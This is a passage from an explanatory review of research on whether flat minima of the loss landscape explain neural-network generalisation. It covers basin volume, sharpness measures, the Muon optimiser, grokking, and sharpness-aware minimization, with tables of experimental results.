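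Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite effect of depth, so its effect probably varies with the task.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) extended the comparison to larger training sets and ten classes. They studied networks in which every weight is 1 or −1, and used a random walk to estimate how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. These estimates give the accuracy that guessing would most probably reach, without any actual guessing. The table shows results for their smallest network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

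| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothes, random | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on the clothes. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. They note that this would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and colleagues, who used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as trained ones.

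The trend is less clear if we compare errors. With 30 images, random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes on the digits as trained ones, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On the clothes, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks trained by gradient descent still made fewer mistakes in every comparison at 600 images. Volume therefore seems to explain a good part of generalisation in these small networks, but not all of it.

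### More data, smaller basins

Even if training favours large basins, the networks in them may not generalise well. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the size of each network's basin on the same small training set. A network trained on 60,000 digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a minimum of the 60-digit landscape, although training on only those 60 digits doesn't find it.

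The basin is defined here as the region where the training loss stays below 0.1, and its size was measured in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights. In the 60-digit landscape, the networks trained on those 60 digits had the largest basins, and networks trained on more data had smaller ones. But the sharper minima in this landscape had much higher test accuracy, which rose from 67.5% after training on 60 digits to 97.7% after training on all 60,000.

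The same happened with small colour photographs. In every image data set tested, training on a given amount of data found minima with larger basins than those of minima learned from more data, when both were measured in the same landscape. This supports the idea that training favours large basins and contradicts the idea that the flattest minimum generalises best.

On this account, more data helps by removing bad solutions. Almost all basins shrink as examples are added, but the largest shrink fastest or disappear, which leaves a previously small basin as the largest. For the digits, the longest distance the weights could move before the loss crossed the threshold fell by about a third with every tenfold increase in data. Similarly, a photograph of a cow on a beach would raise the loss of the grass solution until it was no longer a minimum, without making the animal solution any flatter.

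A small amount of wrongly labelled data shrank the basins much more than the same amount of correctly labelled data. Most sharp minima are therefore probably bad, so looking for them would not be a useful strategy.

Their volume estimates have the problems described above. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between image classifiers were larger than the errors. Other summaries of the distances, such as the average and the minimum, mostly gave the same ranking. Confidence might still explain part of the difference, since a network trained only on those 60 digits may fit them more confidently than one that also had to fit 59,940 others.

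There were exceptions. On the toy spiral problem and on modular arithmetic, with enough data, training found smaller minima than those learned from larger data sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could add up to more volume than a few large ones. They may be right, and these differences in size were no larger than those between random seeds. But without a way to count the basins, this explanation makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute.

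### Wide and deep basins in language models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) connect noise and volume in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained models with 93 and 170 million weights and found two phases of pre-training.

In the early phase, the top curvature jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, the opposite of progressive sharpening. This helps explain why practitioners "warm up" the learning rate, raising it gradually from a low value. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stopped improving for a while. Higher learning rates gave higher spikes. Over most of the range they tested, doubling the peak learning rate required about twice the warm-up.

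In the later phase, the noise mattered most. Under simplifying assumptions, they derived the probability that training ends up in a given basin:

probability ∝ e^(−*L*/τ) / √(product of the eigenvalues)

Here *L* is the loss at the bottom of the basin, and τ is the noise level, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The square root is the same factor that gives a basin's volume. More noise favours wide basins over deeper, narrower ones. For example, when τ = 0.01, a wide basin with curvature 1 and loss 0.01 is 3.7 times as likely as a narrow one with curvature 100 and loss 0. When τ = 0.001, the narrow basin is about 2,200 times as likely as the wide one.

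The models behaved roughly as predicted. After 20,480 steps, training with batches of 0.49 million tokens (words or pieces of words) had led to wider basins, and training with batches of 7.8 million had led to deeper, narrower ones. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly identical loss curves, as expected if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters.

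The comparison of widths is weaker evidence than the loss curves. The large-batch models had processed 16 times as much text by that point, so they had made more progress, and the plots show only one random direction. The derivation assumes that steps are tiny, that training runs long enough to reach equilibrium, and that no direction is level. The last assumption is false for most large networks. Still, if the result holds for larger models, the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pre-training moves them towards deeper but less flat basins.

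In other work on language models, Kalra and colleagues did find progressive sharpening, along with behaviour resembling the edge of stability. They used a different measure of curvature, and their results may also apply to a different stage of training.

### Muon and the limits of the limit

The usual form of the stability limit doesn't apply to Muon, an optimiser that many developers now use for language models. Muon splits the gradient of each weight matrix into directions with different strengths and makes all the strengths equal, so the size of a step no longer depends on the size of the gradient.

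With a single weight, this means moving a fixed distance *s* downhill at every step. From *w* = *s*/2 the weight jumps to −*s*/2 and back again, whatever the curvature *h*, so it can stay near even a very steep minimum. The loss stays at *hs*²/8 until the learning rate falls, so it is higher near a steeper minimum. This mildly favors flat minima but doesn't rule out steep ones.

Researchers have therefore looked for other limits. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, divide the curvature by the size of the gradient. In the one-weight example this gives 1/|*w*|, which equals 2/*s* at *w* = *s*/2 for any curvature, so a run can be at this edge near either a flat minimum or a sharp one.

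Chen and colleagues trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, using Muon without momentum. The curvature along the actual update, measured this way, approached its limit early in training, and the curvature along the steepest available direction approached its own limit later. In plain gradient descent on a parabola, each step exactly reverses the one before at the point where steps stop lowering the loss. With Muon, successive updates were far from exact reversals when the loss stopped falling from one step to the next. They also raised the learning rate partway through training in their smaller models. This could increase the loss at first yet lead to a lower final validation loss, so a brief rise in loss is not a reliable sign that the learning rate is too high.

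Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested whether the limit that works for Adam also applies to Muon, using a small network trained on photographs. Muon ran above the limit without diverging. They suspect that Muon's updates don't line up with the steepest directions, but didn't test this. Once the loss had converged, the ordinary top curvature fell rapidly with Muon but levelled off with Adam.

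In a separate experiment with a convolutional network, Čović and colleagues compared the adaptive sharpness of the final networks:

| Learning rate | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.82 | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| Falling linearly | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Muon reached the flattest minima with a fixed learning rate and the sharpest with a falling one, so the ranking of optimisers by flatness can depend on the learning-rate schedule.

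## Whether flatness predicts accuracy on familiar data

Even if training favours flat minima, flatter networks may not make fewer mistakes. Researchers have tested this by training large collections of networks and comparing each network's sharpness with its accuracy on in-distribution test data. Whether the flatter networks are more accurate depends heavily on how the networks in a collection differ.

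### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested 40 quantities that might predict the generalisation gap. The main collection of networks was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, the optimiser, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Three values of each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could have predicted the gap. Almost all the networks had over 99% training accuracy, so the gap was nearly the same as the test error.

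They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A score of 1 means the measure ranks the networks exactly as the gap does, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The best measure was a form of worst-case sharpness in which the change to each weight is scaled to that weight's size. It scored 0.48, which means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. The Fisher–Rao norm scored only 0.08. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise of about 2 percentage points gave 0.71.

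One setting can produce much of such a correlation. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over the seven settings. On this test, the depth-only measure fell to 0.11, while scaled sharpness rose to 0.52.

The table shows the scores for each setting. The second column ranks the networks by the setting itself, using the usual expectation (for example, that higher learning rates generalise better). The last column uses a version of sharpness that doesn't scale the changes and includes the norm of the weights.

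| Setting that differs | Usual expectation | Scaled sharpness | Unscaled sharpness with norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.36 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Measuring sharpness was hardly more informative than knowing the learning rate or weight decay, and far less informative than knowing the dropout rate. More dropout almost always reduced the gap, but scaled sharpness barely reflected this, and unscaled sharpness tended to rank the networks in reverse order. Still, a single measure worked reasonably well for most of the settings.

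Jiang and colleagues warned that a setting could change both sharpness and the gap without sharpness affecting the gap. They tried to correct for this by measuring how much information sharpness gives about the gap once up to two settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, scaled sharpness scored 0.05, which was higher than the scores of the norm-based measures but about the same as the score of the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points added.

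*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) criticised this design. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' summary, the objection is that the design can hide a measure's failures, and that researchers should instead ask for robustness across different conditions. For example, the average in the last column of the table is 0.40, which looks respectable but hides the −0.36 for dropout.

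### Strong correlations that disappear when groups are combined

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their strong and weak claims on newer kinds of network. They compared only networks with the same architecture and always measured sharpness on the same training points, because changing either changes the loss landscape.

In their most controlled experiment, they trained 200 ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the strength of SAM, the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and whether they used mixup, which blends pairs of images. They kept only networks with at most 1% training error, because further from a minimum, worst-case sharpness partly measures the remaining slope of the loss instead of its curvature.

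Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup, sharpness correlated strongly and positively with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. The two versions differed in whether they corrected for the scale of the outputs.

Suppose, for example, that three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Three more, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. Within each group, τ is 1. But in all nine pairs with one network from each group, the sharper network has the lower error, so τ over all six networks is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

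The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups. Without the correction for output scale, the correlation was −0.68, so the flatter network had the higher test error in about 84% of pairs. Many networks with the same test error differed in sharpness by a factor of ten. The flattest networks were not consistently the most accurate, which counts against both the weak claim and the strong one. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 definitions of sharpness and reached similar conclusions.

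They had found much the same with larger models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Corrected sharpness separated networks trained with dropout or a related method from those trained without it, but neither group was clearly more accurate. The networks with the most errors tended to have the lowest uncorrected sharpness. Sharpness also didn't identify the most accurate of 72 CLIP models, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. This evidence is harder to interpret, because practitioners don't usually train ImageNet models to almost zero training error.

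In both CIFAR-10 collections, networks trained with higher learning rates did turn out flatter, especially within groups. The stability limit would lead us to expect roughly this, although it applies to ordinary curvature, not adaptive sharpness. Whether flatter networks are more or less accurate will then depend on whether a high learning rate helps or hurts accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay help largely by changing the same noise in training. A study that varies all of these settings may therefore be testing one underlying factor several times.

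The learning rate could still improve accuracy by flattening the minimum. Miyagawa derived a chain of results that would allow this. If a minimum is stable under small random batches, then

quotient flatness ≤ 2 × batch size / learning rate

With batches of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 100. The theorem described earlier shows that low quotient flatness in turn limits the test error. But these upper limits don't imply that the flatter of two stable networks will have lower test error. The numerical check used a network with ten hidden units and tested only the limit on flatness.

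### Runs with the same settings

Comparing runs that share the same settings rules out the learning rate as an explanation. Čović and colleagues did this in their work on Muon. For each optimiser, they searched for the settings with the best validation accuracy, then did 64 runs on CIFAR-10 with those settings.

With a fixed learning rate, sharper runs had larger generalisation gaps. The Pearson correlation between adaptive sharpness and the gap was between 0.45 and 0.69 for each optimiser, including SGD, Adam and Muon, so sharpness accounted for about 20–48% of the variation in the gap. The correlation with the raw top eigenvalue was weaker, between 0.27 and 0.49.

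The relationship did not hold across optimisers. Muon's solutions were much flatter than SGD's, but the average gap was 7 percentage points for both. Čović and colleagues took this as a sign that adaptive sharpness still depends partly on how the network is parameterised.

The correlation also disappeared when the learning rate fell during training, which is the more useful case because it gave better networks. Lowering the rate, rather than keeping it fixed, raised validation accuracy from 90% to 94% for Muon, from 80% to 92% for SGD and from 87% to 92% for Adam. The correlation at a fixed rate may arise because the weights keep jumping around until the last step, so a run that happens to stop at a bad moment could be both sharper and less accurate than the others. The researchers did not test this explanation.

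The choice to measure the gap between training and test accuracy, rather than test accuracy itself, also matters. At a fixed learning rate, Adam had the smallest gap, 4 points, but it was less accurate than Muon on the test images because it had fitted the training images less well.

### When more accurate networks are sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. A function with a tight or intricate decision boundary needs more precise weights, whether the task requires that boundary or the network has memorised noise. This view is consistent with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's link between flatness and short descriptions, but not with the conclusion that the simpler function is always better.

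Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small network to separate two circles of points, one inside the other. Random labels made the minima much sharper, consistent with the association Huang and colleagues had drawn between sharp minima and boundaries that twist around memorised points. Mason-Williams and colleagues then kept the labels correct and moved the circles closer together. If the outer circle has radius 1, a boundary halfway between the circles is 0.25 from the points when the inner radius is 0.5, but only 0.05 away when it is 0.9. They trained 100 networks at each spacing. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the minima got sharper as the circles got closer, as measured by both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness.

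This experiment shows that a sharper network isn't necessarily worse. It doesn't contradict the wide-margin argument, because the task didn't allow a wide margin, and the narrow margin did go with a sharp minimum.

They also trained image classifiers with and without common regularisation methods, which are meant to improve performance on new data. Matching runs used the same initial weights and data order. The table gives averages over ten runs of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For both measures, higher values mean sharper minima.

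| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were also the sharpest. They also did better on other measures, such as how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On a data set with 100 classes, augmentation raised accuracy from 53.0% to 69.7% and relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, from 32 to 2,767. But weight decay made the minima sharper without improving accuracy, and on a third data set, SAM alone improved accuracy while lowering the Fisher–Rao norm, another measure of sharpness.

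No level of sharpness was ideal either. Increasing SAM's step size to 0.25 gave sharper networks with 83.5% accuracy, but a step size of 0.5 gave still sharper ones with 62.9%. A very small step size gave networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularised ones.

These results are strong evidence against using flatness to choose between networks trained in different ways. They are weaker evidence that sharpness measures the complexity of the function, because both measures also depend on how confidently a network fits the data. Training accuracy with augmentation was 99.0% (the test accuracy plus the gap), compared with 100% for the unregularised networks. Each misclassified training example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the right label got a probability of at most ½. Mistakes on 1% of examples therefore give an average loss of at least 0.007,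 about 70 times that of the unregularised networks. So part of the extra sharpness probably came from a less complete fit. The same may be true of the circles, because close circles are harder to fit and every network had the same 300 passes through the data.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained the ResNet on images with random labels, then measured its sharpness using the correct ones. With all labels random, relative flatness was only 47, far below the 2,903 of the accurate networks trained with augmentation. Memorising random labels surely requires a more complicated function, so if relative flatness tracked complexity, the memorising networks should have had the higher value. Confidence could explain the result, because the exact formula for relative flatness uses the predicted probabilities but not the labels, and the memorising networks were very confident.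 The Fisher–Rao norm, by contrast, rose steeply to 283, but these networks misclassify most images under the correct labels, so they are not at a minimum of the loss used to measure them.

Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of function complexity and have not resolved cause and effect. They also warn about combining groups, because flatter minima went with smaller gaps among their unregularised networks but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

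### Two measurements of grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training data, reaching perfect training accuracy, but does badly on new data for a long time before its test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers can therefore track flatness within one run, without comparing networks trained in different ways.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, 2025) and Fan and colleagues both did this with modular arithmetic, in which a network learns to calculate remainders, but they got opposite results.

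| | Han and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two-layer transformer | one hidden layer |
| Share of examples used for training | 50% | 33% |
| Measure | relative flatness at the last layer | basin volume over all the weights |
| While test accuracy is low | stays sharp | basin already shrinking |
| As test accuracy rises | becomes much flatter | basin continues to shrink |

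The difference in measures could explain the conflict. Suppose the curvature of one weight in the last layer falls from 10 during memorisation to 1 after grokking, while that of a weight in an earlier layer rises from 1 to 100. The last layer becomes ten times flatter, but the basin shrinks to about a third of its original size, because its size is proportional to 1 / √(product of the curvatures). A change like this is plausible if the early layers learn a precise method of calculation that simplifies the last layer's task. This remains a guess, though, because neither group computed the other's measure, and their networks and training also differed.

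Confidence could also lower relative flatness during grokking. Han and colleagues studied neural collapse, in which the features of all examples in a class gather at one point, and proved that it leads to low relative flatness. For two classes, with each class's features at distance 1 from the overall centre, their limit is

relative flatness ≤ 8λ² × e^(−2λ) / (1 + e^(−2λ))²

where λ is the scale of the classifier's weights. Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowers the limit from 0.84 to 0.009 but doesn't change any predicted label. The shrinking basin is harder to explain this way, since greater confidence lowers the loss at the minimum and leaves more room below the threshold. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple without being flat, and they cite other work in which the complexity of networks fell during grokking.

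Han and colleagues also tried to show that flatness causes higher accuracy. They added a term to the loss that pushes the network towards sharp solutions by rewarding high relative flatness. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% with this term, compared with about 78% without it. When they removed the term after 200 passes through the data in another run, accuracy recovered and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They also saw delayed improvement in a vision transformer and two small language models. A similar term that discouraged neural collapse had no effect on accuracy, so interfering with training does not always lower accuracy.

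Han and colleagues concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. Their experiment is suggestive, but the term they added to the loss may hurt generalisation in ways unrelated to flatness. They note that it conflicts with cross-entropy because it works only when predictions are uncertain, so it may simply stop the network from fitting the data properly. After removing the term, they also used standard regularisation to help accuracy recover. They calculated relative flatness with a closed-form upper bound, and Opazo showed that the value of this kind of shortcut can change when the network's function does not.

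The result is also hard to reconcile with Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that their most accurate networks had the highest relative flatness, although the two groups calculated relative flatness differently, so their numbers aren't comparable. Even if very sharp solutions are bad, making an ordinary solution flatter may not help. Han and colleagues report that encouraging low relative flatness does not substantially improve generalisation, perhaps because SGD already finds solutions that are flat enough.

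### When the flattest solutions provably generalise

A proof can remove some of these confounding factors, but only in a simplified setting. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, studied networks with one hidden layer that fit their data exactly under squared error. With ReLUs, the output is

output = Σ *a*ⱼ × ReLU(θⱼ · *x*)

The vector θⱼ determines which input direction unit *j* responds to, and *a*ⱼ determines how much the unit contributes. Each input is a list of *d* independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. The measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian.

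They first calculated how flat rescaling can make a given solution. Suppose θⱼ has length 1. After multiplying it by α and dividing *a*ⱼ by α, the unit's share of the trace is about

½ × (α² + *d* × *a*ⱼ² / α²)

With *d* = 100 and *a*ⱼ = 1, this is 50.5 at α = 1 and reaches its minimum of 10 at α² = 10. In general the minimum is √*d* × |*a*ⱼ|, so the flattest version of the network that rescaling can produce has a trace of about √*d* times the sum of the absolute output weights.

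If a network has learned the wrong features, so that every hidden unit responds to directions almost perpendicular to the ones that determine the label, the units' outputs are nearly unrelated to the labels, and the network needs large output weights to fit them. Vardhan and colleagues proved that for ReLUs, even the flattest version of such a solution has a trace about √*n* times the lowest possible, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that factor is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Although Dinh and colleagues' rescaling can make a good solution sharp, it can't make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest good ones.

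They also proved that every solution with a trace close to the minimum has low test error, if the labels have very little noise and a network of this kind can approximate the target closely. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise has to be below roughly 0.00007 for labels with a typical size of 1. The theorem supports a version of the weak claim, that the flattest solutions generalise. It doesn't show which of the less flat solutions generalise better, or that training finds the flattest ones.

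Other researchers have constructed examples of flattest solutions that generalise badly. Vardhan and colleagues reply that those examples rely on special inputs, such as lists of numbers that are all 1 or −1. Their own result also relies on a special assumption, that the input directions are independent, so no wrong direction can stand in for the right one as grass can for a cow in photos. In their experiments, with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest solution generalised in most of the tasks the theory covers, but not when a ReLU network learned a target made of a single ReLU.

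The proof does not extend directly to classifiers. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) examined a small network with one input, trained with the two-class form of cross-entropy. Some solutions that fit all the training data are arbitrarily flat, so flatness alone can't guarantee good performance on new data. Flatness combined with low-confidence predictions can guarantee it, and the guarantee is tighter where the network is less confident. A network trained by gradient descent with a high learning rate can stay within the stability limit by learning a smoother function or by becoming more confident, and which one happens may depend on the starting weights.

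## Whether sharpness-aware training improves features by flattening

A good way to test whether flatness improves a network's features is to train the same network with and without a method that favors flat minima. This is better than comparing finished networks, because whatever made one of them flatter may also have changed its features directly. The best-known method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), often improves both accuracy and features. But SAM changes training in several ways at once, so the improvement may not come from the flattening.

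### One step of SAM

SAM tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over *w*: the largest value of loss(*w* + ε), over all ε of length at most ρ

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would be slow, so SAM assumes that it lies straight uphill. Take the earlier two-weight network, with loss ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². With weights (2, 0.51), a learning rate of 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, one step goes as follows:

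1. Compute the gradient at the current weights, which is (0.010, 0.040).
2. Move a distance ρ uphill along it, to (2.012, 0.558).
3. Compute the gradient there, which is (0.069, 0.249).
4. Go back to (2, 0.51) and take an ordinary step with the gradient from step 3, ending at (1.993, 0.485).

Plain gradient descent would have moved to (1.999, 0.506) and left the difference between *w*₁² and *w*₂² almost unchanged. The SAM step reduces that difference slightly. Over thousands of steps, the weights drift along the valley towards (1, 1), its flattest point. Every point in the valley gives the same function, so here SAM flattens the minimum without changing any feature.

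Each SAM step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation, so Foret and colleagues let their runs without SAM train for twice as long and kept the better result. SAM still did better in almost every comparison, and several of its scores were records in 2020. It lowered the test error of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM.

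Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also flattened the loss around the trained network. In one network, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, was about 24 at the end of training without SAM and 1.0 with it. However, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM-trained networks can be sharper by other measures.

Some details of SAM fit badly with the idea that flattening is what helps. SAM leaves out part of the exact gradient of its objective for speed, and when Foret and colleagues put that part back, accuracy fell. Their theoretical argument concerns the worst change to the weights for the whole training set, but in practice SAM finds the worst change for one batch or a small part of one, and smaller parts gave better networks. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) identifies these small subsets as key to the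 method's success. A defender of flatness could answer that sharpness over the whole training set is the wrong measure, since Foret and colleagues found that sharpness computed on small subsets predicted the generalisation gap better.

### Reading features with a probe

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, studied features directly by training networks on images with two labelled features that usually occur together, such as a bird and its background. They then froze each network, removed its last layer and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read one of the two features from the network's internal representation. They trained and tested the probe on images in which the two features were unrelated, so it could not use one to guess the other. A low probe error means the network represents the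 feature clearly.

They called the feature with the lower probe error in SGD-trained networks "easier". The table gives probe errors averaged over four runs.

| Data | Easier feature | SGD | SAM | Harder feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% | gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | bird | 11.7% | 7.8% | background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digit joined to a photograph (CIFAR-MNIST) | digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
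| Digit joined to a picture of clothing (FMNIST-MNIST) | digit | 5.8% | 0.3% | clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM reduced the error for the harder feature on all four data sets. The improvement is clear on CelebA, but on Waterbirds it is only 2.1 points, about the same as the standard deviation between SAM runs, so it could be due to chance. Error on the ordinary test changed much less, falling from 4.7% to 4.3% on CelebA.

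SAM narrowed the gap between the two features on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but widened it on the other two data sets because the easier feature improved more. Springer and colleagues describe the effect as balancing, but these results more strongly support the claim that SAM improves features in general.

The harder feature is also sometimes a shortcut we don't want the network to use, such as the background in Waterbirds. A probe measures how well a network represents a feature, but not whether its classifier uses that feature. A network trained with SAM on cows in meadows might represent both the animal and the grass more clearly and still label a cow on a beach as a camel. The advantage is that someone could then retrain the last layer on a few balanced photographs to use the animal.

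### A line and a spiral

To find out why SAM has this effect, Springer and colleagues made a small artificial task in which each example has four numbers. The first two give a point on a straight line, with one class on each half. The other two give a point on a spiral, with one class on each arm. Either pair is enough to predict the label, but the spiral is much harder to learn.

Their network separately turns each pair into a single number, *e* for the line and *h* for the spiral. Its output is *v*ₑ*e* + *v*ₕ*h*, so the researchers could test each feature directly. They simplified SAM so that only the last-layer weights, *v*ₑ and *v*ₕ, move uphill in step 2, though the final step still updates all the weights. Both SGD and this simplified SAM learned to predict the labels perfectly, but SGD learned the spiral badly. Simplified SAM learned it well, and did better as ρ increased.

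For an example whose label is 1, the update to the earlier layers is proportional to

σ(−output) × (*v*ₑ × gradient of *e* + *v*ₕ × gradient of *h*)

The factor σ(−output) is the example's importance, which is close to 0 when the network is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. The factors *v*ₑ and *v*ₕ act as separate learning rates for the two features.

Suppose a batch has two examples, A and B, both with label 1. In A, the network has learned the line well but not the spiral, so *e* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. In B, it has learned neither well, so *e* = *h* = 0.2. Both *v*ₑ and *v*ₕ start at 1, and ρ is 0.5.

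| | Ordinary step | Simplified SAM step |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for the line, *v*ₑ | 1 | 0.53 |
| Learning rate for the spiral, *v*ₕ | 1 | 0.83 |
| Importance of example A | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Importance of example B | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Moving uphill makes the predictions worse, and the quickest way to do that is to reduce the weight on the line, which contributes most to them. The examples then become more equal in importance, because A no longer looks so well learned, and learning slows down more for the line than for the spiral. Together, these two effects almost double A's push towards learning the spiral, from 0.10 to 0.19, while its push towards the line rises only to 0.12.

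To test whether these effects cause the improvement, Springer and colleagues went back to SGD and set the ratio of *v*ₕ to *v*ₑ by hand, either only where it affects the importance of examples or only where it affects the learning rates. Each change on its own improved the spiral feature by a similar amount. Making both changes together matched the improvement from simplified SAM. So in this task, the two effects can explain the whole improvement without flatness.

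The evidence from real images is less complete. With ordinary SAM on CelebA and Waterbirds, the examples became more equal in importance, and those that a network fitted poorly using the harder feature became more important. The researchers couldn't check the effect on learning rates, because ordinary SAM moves the weights in every layer and no one knows how each layer represents each feature.

### Flattest solutions that memorise

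If SAM helps only by finding flat minima, it should fail when the flattest minima generalize poorly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this prediction in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on 100 examples, applying SAM to one example at a time. Theory suggests that this version of SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian, which was their measure of sharpness.

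The answer depended on small changes to the network. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a unit's input.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Biases only | no | no |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

As supporters of flatness would expect, Wen and colleagues proved that in the first two networks every solution with the lowest possible trace generalises, given enough data (or, with batch normalisation, a suitably varied training set). The result without biases agrees with the theorem of Vardhan and colleagues described earlier, which also covers networks without biases. With batch normalisation, the right features are visible in the weights. After training with SAM, the first-layer weights attached to the two relevant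 inputs had a norm of about 42 each, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

Biases make memorisation possible. The network can give every training example its own hidden unit, with a bias that keeps the unit off for all other inputs. It then outputs 0 for everything it hasn't seen. Wen and colleagues proved that this solution can be as flat as any. At an exact fit under squared error,

trace of the Hessian = 2 × average squared length of the output's gradient

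In a network with biases, the squared length for an example with label 1 or −1 is at least 2√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, the trace is at least 4 × √31, or about 22. The memorising network reaches this minimum. So does a network with four active units, which respond to combinations of the two relevant inputs and give the right answer every time. The two networks have the same trace, even though the four-unit network uses the right features and the memorising network has learned nothing general.

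In experiments with biases only, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution performed much worse on new data. After 4,000 passes through the data, its performance was getting worse. Flattening can therefore hurt performance on new data, which confirms that it affects what a network learns.

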